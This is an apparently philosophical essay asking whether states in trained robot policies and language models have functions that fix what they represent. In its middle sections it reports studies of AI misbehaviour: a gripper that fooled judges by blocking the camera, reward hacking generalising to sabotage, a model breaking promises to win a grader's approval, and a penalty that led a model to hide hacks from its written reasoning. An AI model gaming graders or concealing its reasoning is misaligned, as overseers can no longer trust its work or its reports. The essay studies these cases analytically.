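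Containing a world model in this sense is different from having a state with the function of detecting mugs. The theorem depends only on what the agent does, not on its history. Butlin's copy of a reinforcement learning agent would make the same choices as the original, so it would contain the same model, even though the results of its own actions never shaped it. The theorem also doesn't identify any internal state such as F. The model is implicit in the agent's choices across many goals, and Richens and colleagues note that they have not shown the agent uses it, for example to plan.

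The assumption that the agent observes the complete state also removes the distality problem, because it leaves no gap between the mug and the image. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and allows the agent to choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still concern the real states. To choose the goal with the better chance of success, the agent needs a policy that reflects the real probabilities, even if the agent can never observe whether it succeeded.

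Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the world behind them. If a robot's only goal is that its camera should show a lifted mug, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot has a model of anything beyond the images.

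## Is the reward given for the outcome or for a reading of it?

A robot learning to put a mug in a sink is trained on a number from a success detector, such as a camera connected to a classifier. The result of each attempt can change the policy only through this detector, so the distality problem arises a second time. Training may have strengthened F because the movements F guided put a mug in the sink, or only because those movements produced a certain output from the detector.

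As with the judges who rewarded falsehoods that they believed, the detector's output explains every reward, whereas the mug explains only the rewards for attempts that put it in the sink. But the output would explain the rewards at least as well as the mug no matter how good the detector was, so this comparison can't show whether the reward is given for the outcome or for the reading. The same reasoning would imply that a frog's visual system represents the state of its blood, because a fly helps the frog survive only through later effects, such as nutrients in its blood, which explain the survival at least as well as the fly does. Millikan doesn't draw that conclusion. It is more useful to ask whether the output and the outcome differed in training, and whether the policy could get more reward by following the output.

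### Errors that a policy can exploit

Suppose the detector that determines the reward is wrong in a random 10% of attempts. Putting the mug in the sink earns 0.9 on average and leaving it out earns 0.1, so the best policy still puts it in. A state that tracked the detector's output instead of the mug would earn the robot no extra reward, because the robot can't predict the errors from anything it perceives.

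Another detector may make no random errors but mistake bowls for mugs. A bowl in the sink then gets the same reward as a mug, so training does not teach the policy to tell them apart. If bowls are easier to grip, training favours an internal state that finds bowls. If the robot puts a bowl in the sink in 10% of its early attempts, this detector is at first as accurate as the random one, but it becomes less accurate as the policy learns to fetch bowls.

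*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested random errors in a related setting, where the detector gave no reward but decided when a robot should move on to its next command. A 10% error rate did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success damaged performance far more than missed successes did. The paper notes that its artificial errors were independent of one another, while a real detector that is wrong at one moment may well be wrong at the next.

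### What different detectors respond to

| Detector | What its output depends on | A failure it could count as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sensor | Force, weight, or the gap between the gripper's fingers | A bowl of the same weight is in the sink |
| Vision model | Camera images and the instruction | The mug is behind the sink but looks as if it were inside |
| Human judge | What the person sees and believes | The same, if the person sees the video from only one camera |
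| Learned reward model | Whatever helped it predict earlier human verdicts | The attempt is unlike any that people judged |
| Unit tests for code | The program's output for chosen inputs | The program fails on inputs that no test covers |

With a weight sensor under the sink, photographs of mugs can't trigger the reward, because they weigh almost nothing. Sensors in the arm measure the outcome less directly. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tests detectors on simulated episodes labelled "success", some of which actually failed. One detector uses 39 statistics about the speed of the arm's joints, and another uses three measurements from the final camera image, two for the object's position and one for its apparent size. Joint speeds can reveal a dropped mug only if dropping it changes how the arm moves. A false success that neither detector catches may stay in the data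 for later training.

Vision models can look very reliable on recordings from a single source. *RoboJev* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on one type of robot, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the detector gets right. In *TOPReward* (2026), which used 279 attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time. However, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested thirteen models on 2,197 attempts from fourteen sources, and the best had a balanced accuracy of only 77%. On assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts, no model exceeded 60%, where guessing would give 50%. (The strongest models of late 2026 were not among the thirteen.)

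A policy can also exploit these errors. The models tended to judge ambiguous evidence as "success", and they had trouble with grippers that looked closed but never touched the part. *Robometer* (2026) reports that during actual training, a rival reward model, RoboReward, often gave the maximum score of 5 when the robot handled something other than the target bowl. The target bowl can't explain those rewards. But the robot did handle some object each time, so the rewards could have helped give a state the function of detecting things to grasp, which is still distal but much less specific than detecting the target bowl.

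People can rarely judge every attempt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore asked people to compare pairs of short clips and trained a reward model on their choices. The system needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. As *B-Pref* (2021) sets out, such a model predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 0 with probability

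P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₀)],

where R₁ and R₀ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 73%. Training adjusts the model to fit people's choices, so anything that misleads the judges can end up in the reward.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an early example. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience. But a simulated gripper meant to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

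In this case, the judges' reports didn't match the outcome during training, and the policy learned to make it look as if the gripper had grasped the object. But the gripper had to be in line with the object to create that appearance, so training may have kept a state that tracked where the object was. The judges' error changed what the policy did with respect to the object, but it doesn't follow that the policy's states only had functions concerning images.

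Developers can combine detectors to reduce the number of failures that get rewarded. If a weight sensor and a camera each register 10% of failures as successes, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of failures. This helps only if the reward requires both to register success. If the system adds their scores instead, the policy can exploit whichever detector is easier to trigger falsely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

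### Passing the tests

For programming tasks, the detector is often a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. A program that fails on 5% of all inputs still has a 0.95²⁰ chance, or about 36%, of passing 20 randomly chosen tests and being rewarded in training.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Efroni (2026) observes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and AI judges can be unreliable at noticing it, and so measures it with tasks in which a program can detect the hacks. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model information about reward hacking, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks. The model learned to hack the tasks, and then also misbehaved in other settings, for instance by attempting sabotage.

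Language models can also learn about the detector itself, because their training text describes graders, the programs or models that score their work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended result behave identically as long as the grader rewards that result. To distinguish the two, the researchers gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards.

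In one test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and completing a task. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In another model, training to reward-hack increased the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 points.

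Adding levels where the coin is elsewhere worked for CoinRun, but a similar remedy may fail here, because a policy that correctly predicts the grader's verdict earns full reward in every environment developers add. Højmark and colleagues conclude that more varied training may not remove this strategy.

They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had different internal representations for environments that were easier to hack and those that were harder. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is close to what Shea's theory requires for a state to represent the grader, since the state's connection with the grader seems to help explain the model's success. Such a state can also be wrong. In an example from OpenAI, a model recognises that it is in an alignment test but mistakenly concludes that the grader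 rewards following every instruction.

A grader is outside the model, so a state whose function is to track the grader could have a distal function, though not the one developers wanted. A robot policy that receives only images of a kitchen has much less information about how its detector works, so this form of the problem is less pressing in the case of the mug.

According to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This may be because training now selects for the intended results, or because graders have become harder to mislead. In the second case, a model that tracks its grader would also cheat less.

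### A penalty that fell on words

A detector can also respond to talk about an outcome instead of the outcome itself. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

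If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1). In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. The developers wanted fewer hacks, but the penalty depended on the words in the model's reasoning, and training reduced mentions of hacks.

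### What a state was selected for

Even when a state becomes stronger in training, it may not be what earned the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the spread of any trait during training follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

Here s measures how strongly an attempt shows the trait, T is the average of s, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of that attempt. The second term is zero if the same attempt always shows the trait to the same degree. Suppose that half of a robot's attempts earn a reward, and that an update multiplies the probability of rewarded attempts by 1.2 and that of the rest by 0.8. If the gripper blocks the camera in 80% of the rewarded attempts and 40% of the rest, the update raises the overall share of attempts with a blocked camera from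 60% to 64%.

The calculation is the same whether blocking the camera misled the judges or only coincided with good grasps. In one experiment by Soubki and colleagues, a trait spread because it was correlated with what earned the reward, although the reward did not depend on the trait. Philosophers follow Elliott Sober in distinguishing selection *of* a trait, which includes such cases, from selection *for* it, which requires the trait to have contributed to success. Functions depend on selection for a trait, so showing that F grew stronger while the robot was earning rewards does not establish that F has the function of detecting mugs.

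Researchers are starting to separate these causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. For F, an informative experiment would be to train copies of a policy with different detectors and see which differences alter F.

### Animals also learn from readings

The strongest reason to think that a detector doesn't rule out distal functions is that animals have detectors too. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, the food changes its brain only through signals, such as the response of its taste receptors and the activity that follows in its reward system. These signals can be wrong. For example, rats will also work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Yet Shea thinks that when a macaque learns to reach for a grape, the outcome that learning stabilised is getting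 the grape, not a signal in the macaque's brain.

A plausible explanation is that the reward system has its own evolutionary history. Ancestors that found sweet food rewarding left more offspring because the food gave them energy, and sweetness without energy brought no such benefit. The reward system may therefore have the function of detecting nutritious food, which would make its response to saccharin an error. What the rat learns through this system can inherit a connection with food, as Shea describes for an infant's memory of a face.

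Evolved detectors can also be triggered by a substitute for the real thing. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which a researcher lengthened the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds by gluing on feathers, and those males mated more. If the function of the females' preference is to find healthy mates, the added feathers misled the females.

Not every learned function requires an evolved reward system. In Shea's example, a rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain acquires a task function, even though the stimulation bypasses what its reward system evolved to detect. The function of the pressing is to produce the stimulation, not to get food. So the evolution of the reward system seems to matter mainly for which outcome a learned function concerns.

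Designers' corrections could play a similar part for robots. OpenAI's researchers changed what the judges saw because the gripper had not really grasped the object. If a policy then learns from the improved verdicts, it is rewarded partly because somebody cared about real grasps and removed a source of error. A detector that has passed many such checks has a history a little like a reward system's.

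Natural selection can remove an error without anyone noticing it, since an animal that eats only saccharin starves anyway, whereas designers correct only the errors they find. If 5% of rewarded attempts are false successes, a team that inspects 50 rewarded attempts at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one false success. If only 0.1% are false, the chance is 5%. Errors that the policy learns to exploit become more frequent and so easier to find, unless they also fool the inspectors.

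A rat's reward system evolved before the rat began to learn, but designers may correct a faulty detector halfway through training. States that formed before the correction can survive it, and later rewards may or may not help maintain them.

Natural selection is relevant here because reward systems persisted or disappeared as a result of outcomes that didn't depend on their own signals, not because it is natural. Designers' corrections can play the same role if the designers look in the sink, but not if they only check the detector against another reading of the same video.

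### Mugs made of variables

Many robot policies learn in a simulator, where the program stores the position of a mug as numbers. It can compute the reward from these numbers, such as 1 whenever the mug's coordinates lie inside the sink. This rules out errors by a camera or judge, although the programmer's rule may be wrong, for instance if it also accepts a mug that hovers above the sink. A vision model used as the judge would again sometimes misread the outcome. On two of FailBench's sources, where the simulator had determined the outcomes, the best vision model's balanced accuracy was 77%, about the same as on real recordings.

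The difference between distal and proximal still holds inside a simulator. The policy receives rendered images, while the reward depends on the variables that generate them. A programmer could place a flat picture of a mug beside a simulated mug that the gripper can lift, and training would then favour a state that distinguishes them. F could thus acquire the function of responding to something beyond its input, but that thing would be part of a running program. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real objects made of data. On this view, F would detect a real object, though not a physical mug.

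Now suppose engineers copy the policy to a real robot without changing its parameters. F activates when the robot faces a china mug, and the gripper lifts the mug. If F's function is to detect simulated mugs, this activation is an error, although a useful one. F is correct in both settings if its function is to detect something simulated and real mugs share, such as a cylinder with a handle in a certain place. It is debatable whether simulated mugs have this shape, since no part of the computer's memory is cylindrical.

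Those who think F's function is to detect real mugs can also appeal to the engineers, who built the simulated mugs as stand-ins for real ones. The engineers may even have tried several simulators and kept the one whose policies worked best on real robots. Real mugs would then help to explain why that simulator was used, but simulated mugs would still explain why training kept F. Similarly, if a team chooses among ten saved versions of a policy that all contain F, its choice doesn't explain why training kept F.

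If the parameters stay fixed after the transfer, F's training history doesn't change, however often the robot lifts real mugs. If the robot keeps learning from real attempts, successful ones can strengthen or maintain F. On Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory, F's function could then come to concern real mugs, provided the new rewards would have corrected F if it had started to fail.

### Varying the simulated world

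Engineers often use domain randomisation to help policies transfer. They randomly change features of the simulation between episodes, such as colours, lighting, camera position, friction and object weight, hoping that the real world will fall within the range. A policy that relies on a white patch at a fixed place in the image will then earn little reward.

This resembles the constancy that Schulte requires, and because the variation happens during training, it also answers Balthazar's point about unused capacities. Schulte's theory gives a stronger reason to attribute a distal function to a robot trained in a thousand randomised kitchens than to one trained on one white mug under one lamp.

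However, randomisation only varies what the programmers thought to vary. If every simulated mug has the same unnaturally sharp outline, that outline causes F as consistently as the mug's variables do. Every mug is also still simulated, however much the kitchens vary. Balthazar's general objection still applies too, because some relation within the images may stay the same whenever F is active.

Using several simulators might help with this last problem. If they store objects in different formats, no one type of variable is present in all of them, just as no single sign of a snake was present whenever Dretske's rat detected one. But they all model the same arrangement, which supports the view that F's function concerns something that simulated and real mugs share. Training on some real attempts as well would further support that view.

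### Training inside a prediction

A policy can also train inside a learned world model, a network trained on recordings to predict the result of each action. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the next images or a compressed version of them, and another network may evaluate the result. Unlike an ordinary simulator, such a system may have no variable for the mug's position.

Navasardyan and colleagues describe WorldGym, a system for evaluating policies. It used GPT-4o to judge generated videos after GPT-4o had reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on real ones. If a real video seems to show a mug in the sink, someone can go and look. A generated video has no separate outcome for the judge to get wrong, so one can only ask what would have happened if a real robot had made the same movements.

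The answer depends on how well the world model predicts, and therefore on its training data. If that data includes recordings of grippers closing on posters and lifting nothing, the world model may predict this correctly, and the policy may learn to avoid posters. Real objects would then have shaped the policy's rewards, but only through what happened to other robots or to the same robot earlier. This is similar to imitation learning, except that the policy's own choices affect the predicted results.

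Developers can make the connection more direct by alternating between the two kinds of practice. They run the policy on real mugs, train the world model on the results, and then train the policy further in the improved model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a grasp by the rim will hold, so the policy learns to use it. When the real mug slips, the new recordings correct the prediction, and the next round of practice no longer rewards that grasp. A state that persists through many such rounds persists partly because of what real mugs did when the robot acted on them, even if most of its rewards came from predictions.

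## Does machine training count as the right kind of history?

Even if F has lasted through a million training steps because of what it does, that may not be enough to give it a function. Philosophers developed their theories of function mainly for things like hearts and zebra stripes, which evolved in populations where some animals left more offspring than others. Training usually adjusts a single network, which doesn't reproduce or compete with other networks.

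### Five kinds of history

Butlin finds a common pattern in evolution and learning. A population or learning system has features that can change, receives inputs from an environment, and produces outputs that affect it. Feedback then determines which features persist. The table compares five processes in roughly these terms.

| Process | What varies | What the process retains | What the feedback depends on | Do the system's actions affect its later inputs? |
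|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits, across a population | Traits whose bearers leave more offspring | How the bearers fare in their actual surroundings | Yes, since animals move around and change their surroundings |
| Trial-and-error learning | What one animal does in a given situation | The tendency to do what brought a reward | The reward that followed the action | Usually |
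| Supervised gradient descent | The parameters of one network, in small calculated steps | Parameter values that bring outputs closer to the recorded answers | The match between output and recorded answer | No |
| Imitation learning | The parameters of one network, in small calculated steps | Parameter values that bring movements closer to the demonstrator's | The match with the recorded movement | Not during training, but they do once the robot runs |
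| Reinforcement learning | The actions the policy tries, and its parameters | Parameter values that make well-rewarded actions more probable | The success detector's verdict on the result | Yes, except in one-step tasks |

Imitation learning is normally supervised gradient descent with recorded movements as the answers, so those two rows differ mainly in where the answers come from. The last column matters for whether a system has goals in Butlin's sense. Functions don't require goals, so the dispute about functions depends on the other columns.

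### Does something have to reproduce?

In Millikan's theory, things with functions belong to families whose members are copies of earlier members. *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* (Garson and Papineau 2019) discusses a challenge from the philosopher Kingsbury, who holds that anyone who describes a process as selection must say what reproduces in it and forms a lineage. If someone weighs two hypotheses and discards one, the other survives without reproducing, which Kingsbury calls mere sorting.

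Gradient descent has trouble meeting this demand because it starts with one network and keeps changing it. After 1,000 updates, 1,001 versions have existed, one after another. Researchers often describe this process as selection. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), for example, training selects a network from a hypothesis class, the set of all networks with the same architecture but different parameters. But the other networks in the class were only mathematical possibilities. Even if we called each version the offspring of the one before, every version except the last would have exactly one offspring, so none of them would have reproduced more successfully than another.

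Millikan's theory also allows for derived functions. If a mechanism has the function of producing things that help in a certain way, its products can derive functions from it even if they are new and have never been copied. Engineers have reused gradient descent in one project after another because it works, so the method has something like a lineage, and F might derive a function from it. That function would depend on why engineers kept the method. It may concern only the loss if they kept it because it lowers the loss, but may concern mugs if they kept it because the robots it trained could lift mugs.

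### Outlasting a rival

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, considers derived functions unnecessary and sees no good reason to require copying. Selection matters to a theory of function because it explains why a trait exists, which of its effects are accidents, and how it can fail to do what it is for. If one thing outlasts another because of something it does, that history explains the same things. Garson therefore defines a trait's function as the activity that caused it to reproduce *or persist* more successfully than others in a population.

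Garson and Papineau illustrate this with a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things aren't. One synapse, or connection between nerve cells, links a cell that responds to red with a cell that triggers feeding. A second links a cell that responds to blue with the same feeding cell. Because only the red things feed the rat, its brain keeps the first synapse and eliminates the second. The surviving synapse now has the function of causing feeding. On theories like Millikan's, its activity represents something edible, and on Neander's it represents something red.

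One worry about Garson's theory is that it gives functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson first replied that the rocks don't form a population, because they don't affect how long the others last. Critics then pointed out that rocks do affect this when they grind one another down in a rockfall or a tumbler. Garson now requires the members of a population to affect one another's prospects by using the same resources, as animals do at a water hole.

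Some synapses do seem to compete. In experiments from the 1960s, researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the next few months, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and this continued after the cover was removed. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept the usual proportion of cells that respond to both eyes, which suggests that disuse alone did not cause the change. The researchers concluded that connections from the open eye had displaced those from the covered eye.

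Gradient descent doesn't always involve such competition. Suppose a small network learns the rat's task using two connections, one of strength v₁ from "red" to "eat" and one of strength v₂ from "blue" to "eat". Both start at 0.5, the right output is 1 for red things and 0 for blue things, and each update removes half of the error. After one example of each colour, v₁ has grown to 0.75 and v₂ has shrunk to 0.25, but neither affected the other. If v₂ had never existed, v₁ would still be 0.75. These connections are more like the rocks scattered on the beach than the synapses in the kitten's brain.

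The result is different if two cues always occur together. Suppose every edible thing is both red and round, and v₂ is now the strength of the connection from "round". The output is v₁ + v₂, and both connections grow in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − (v₁ + v₂). If both start at 0, each ends up at 0.5. If v₁ starts at 0.9 and v₂ at 0, each grows by only 0.05. We might treat the remaining error as a limited resource that the connections use up. But then whether F had a function could depend on whether some other feature happened to be active at the same time, which seems to have little to do with whether F detects mugs.

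Reinforcement learning fits Garson's theory better, because the system tries different actions, which compete for probability. If a policy gives three grasps probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first works when the robot tries it, training might raise that grasp's probability to 0.6, leaving 0.4 for the other two. An image classifier's possible answers also share a total probability of 1, but training raises the probability of the answer that matches the label, without any answer being tried and found to work.

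Soubki and colleagues showed that training follows the Price equation, but that doesn't make it the kind of selection Millikan requires. Fernando (2012) argues that most theories of selection among brain connections fit Price's approach even though they involve nothing that replicates and passes on variations. The approach is general enough to apply outside biology.

Garson does not offer the theory as an account of artefacts. So if a network's features fail to meet the theory's conditions, we can conclude at most that they lack the kind of functions that biological traits have.

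### Learning without rivals

On Shea's theory, learning from feedback can give a single system a task function by stabilising an outcome, so no population is needed. Whether gradient descent counts as this kind of learning depends on how it treats a state's effects.

Let v be the strength of the link from F to the answer "mug", and p the probability that the network gives to that answer. In a simple classifier, each example changes v by

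Δv = η × F × (y − p),

where η is the step size and y is 1 if the recorded answer is "mug" and 0 otherwise. If F is inactive, the link doesn't change. Suppose F has a value of 1 in ten examples, p is 0.6 in each, and the recorded answer is "mug" in nine of them. The changes, all calculated before any update, add up to η × (9 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6), or 3η, so the link grows. If only six of the answers were "mug", the changes would cancel out. Training therefore strengthens the link because F goes with the answer "mug" more often than the network's predictions already allow for.

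Hebb's rule, a well-known account of how brain connections change, lacks this sensitivity to success. It strengthens a connection when activity in one cell frequently activates the other, so the corresponding formula would be roughly Δv = η × F × p, with no term for the right answer. Garson thinks that because Hebb's rule involves no selection, it does not create new functions on its own and at most amplifies existing ones. His reason would apply to much of gradient descent too. On Shea's theory, however, Hebb's rule and gradient descent differ, because only gradient descent corrects the connection when the answer is wrong.

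The formula also shows how the kinds of training differ. In a similarly simple policy that imitates demonstrations, y records whether the demonstrator made a certain movement. In a policy-gradient method, y records whether the policy itself made the movement, and the advantage multiplies the whole expression. Training on labels can keep F because F correlates with a label, imitation can keep it because it correlates with the demonstrator's movement, and a policy-gradient method can keep it because it correlates with the success of the system's own movement. Shea's theory could therefore count all three as learning from feedback without giving F a distal function in all three.

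A thing can persist because of its effects without having a function, so not every such history counts. Butlin repeats Christopher Boorse's example of a leaking gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Shea excludes such cases by listing the processes that confer functions. Learning is on the list because, like natural selection, it produces complex systems that achieve outcomes robustly. Butlin argues that machine learning does this too, and that learning methods themselves have functions from evolution or design. That is a good reason to include gradient descent, although Shea's own reasons come from cognitive science and concern animals.

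In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) objects to this general approach, using Dretske as the main example. Wu argues that learning can give a state the function of indicating something only if the system already has the right causal organisation, so learning can't explain how representation began. In a neural network, engineers supply that organisation, including the layers and possible connections, before training begins, so their design is part of the explanation of F. Training may still affect what F represents.

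### Copies and accidents

A company might train one policy, copy it to 10,000 robots and never change the parameters again. On a historical theory of function, freezing the parameters makes little difference. Garson compares having a function to being someone's sibling or being an igneous rock, which are properties a thing has because of its past. Its present condition affects only whether it can *perform* the function. Butlin similarly holds that a system trained by reinforcement learning remains an agent after it stops learning, because its outputs still result from that learning.

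The copies are a harder case, because only the first robot was trained. Copying a file 10,000 times reproduces F, which might seem enough for Millikan's theory, but it is not selection. F would gain a function of its own from this process only if versions with F spread further than versions without it, and did so because of something F does. Otherwise the copies, like the original, could have at most a derived function.

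On Garson's theory, the question is whether the copy's F is the same trait as the original's. Garson allows a particular synapse to gain a function by outlasting a particular rival, but no part of the 10,000th robot has outlasted a rival. The best answer seems to be that the copy's F exists because the original's F persisted, and so it has the same function. Shea's theory needs a similar extension, because feedback stabilised the behaviour only in the original. If F had no function in the copies, a company could eliminate the function by moving the policy to a new computer and deleting the old file, which is hard to believe.

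A copied file is different from a second network that learns to imitate the first. Butlin doesn't count the imitator as an agent. Its parameters came from matching the first network's recorded outputs, whereas a copy has the same parameter values that training on outcomes produced in the original. A historical theory can therefore treat the copy like the original without treating the imitator that way.

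The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. As Landau and Keren explain, classical teleosemantics implies that Swampman's internal states have no content, because they have no history of selection or successful use. For a network, the equivalent is a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained policy exactly. A robot running this file would lift mugs as well as one running the trained policy, but its F would never have been selected for anything.

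Many people find this result absurd. Butlin accepts a parallel result, that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Shea agrees that a new Swampman would have no settled content, but thinks it could gain content by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. The accidental policy could therefore acquire functions if it went on learning. If the company froze its parameters, the policy might lift mugs for years without its F ever having the function of detecting mugs.

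### Functions from use

Perhaps the purposes of the people who build and use an AI system, rather than its training, determine what its parts are for. But engineers didn't design F and may not know that it exists. Iwan Williams reports that Hurshman (2024), in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, concluded that the components of opaque networks have no functions that come from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

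Williams replies in a conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026). An etiological function is one that comes from a thing's history. In Williams's account, a whole system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A component has a deployment function to do something if doing it contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows that it does.

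Williams's example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans wanted concrete that would last in the sea but knew nothing about these structures. Williams still thinks the minerals had the function of forming them, because that is how they helped the concrete serve its purpose. In the same way, F could have the function of carrying information about mugs if that is how it helps a robot do what its owners use it for.

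On this view, a model trained only on text could gain distal functions without further training. Suppose a café connects an unmodified language model to its kitchen and uses it to track real mugs from typed reports. If G helps by carrying information about which mugs are clean, then G has the function of doing so, and it misrepresents when it gets this wrong. PaLM's states could gain such functions from their use in SayCan, and the accidental policy's F could gain one as soon as someone put it to use. The kind of training would still affect how well a state carries information about mugs, but would no longer determine whether the state has the function of doing so.

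Williams argues that this suits interpretability research better than etiological functions do, because researchers usually want to predict and fix failures in a system's current use. If a robot reaches for a photograph of a mug, its owner has a fault to fix, regardless of what the robot's training rewarded.

Deployment functions don't remove the distality problem, though. The café's owner wants clean mugs, so the function of the *whole system* is clearly distal. But G could contribute to it by carrying information about mugs or about sentences in the reports, which correlate with mugs. Williams's definition needs something like Shea's requirement of an unmediated explanation to choose between these two options. G's content could also change from one user to the next. If a novelist uses the same model to write about imaginary mugs, G's function may be to track the story, even though the parameters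 are the same.

Garson objects that basing teleosemantics on intentions would be circular, because intentions are themselves representations. Shea makes a related point about language. The word "cat" may be about cats because it makes people think about cats, but this explanation can't also tell us what the thoughts are about. Williams can avoid the circle by applying the theory only to AI systems and explaining human intentions in some other way. But F's content would then depend on people's thoughts, as a word's meaning does, unlike the content of a state in a toad's brain.

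Defenders of etiological functions can also use Butlin's distinction between proper and expedient functions. The café's use of the language model came too late to explain why G responds as it does, so it gives the model only an expedient function, which doesn't determine content. Butlin argues similarly about text generation. When a pretrained model writes a long passage, each word becomes part of its next input, so choosing words for their later effects would be useful. Butlin denies that this makes the model an agent, because its training never selected words for those effects.

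The Roman example is only a limited problem for this reply. If builders kept using a mixture because harbours made from it had lasted, the minerals' structures help explain why the recipe survived. An etiological theory could then give the minerals the same function as Williams does. The two views clearly disagree only about cases like the first batch, whose durability had not yet influenced what anyone made.

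Similarly, etiological theorists disagree about the café's model only while using it doesn't change its parameters. Suppose the café records each time the model wrongly reports that a mug is clean, and the developers retrain it on those records. If G persists because it helps the model avoid such mistakes, its use in the café has become part of its history. The theorists can then agree that this use gave G a new function, though they would still have to ask whether that function concerns the mugs or the staff's reports about them.
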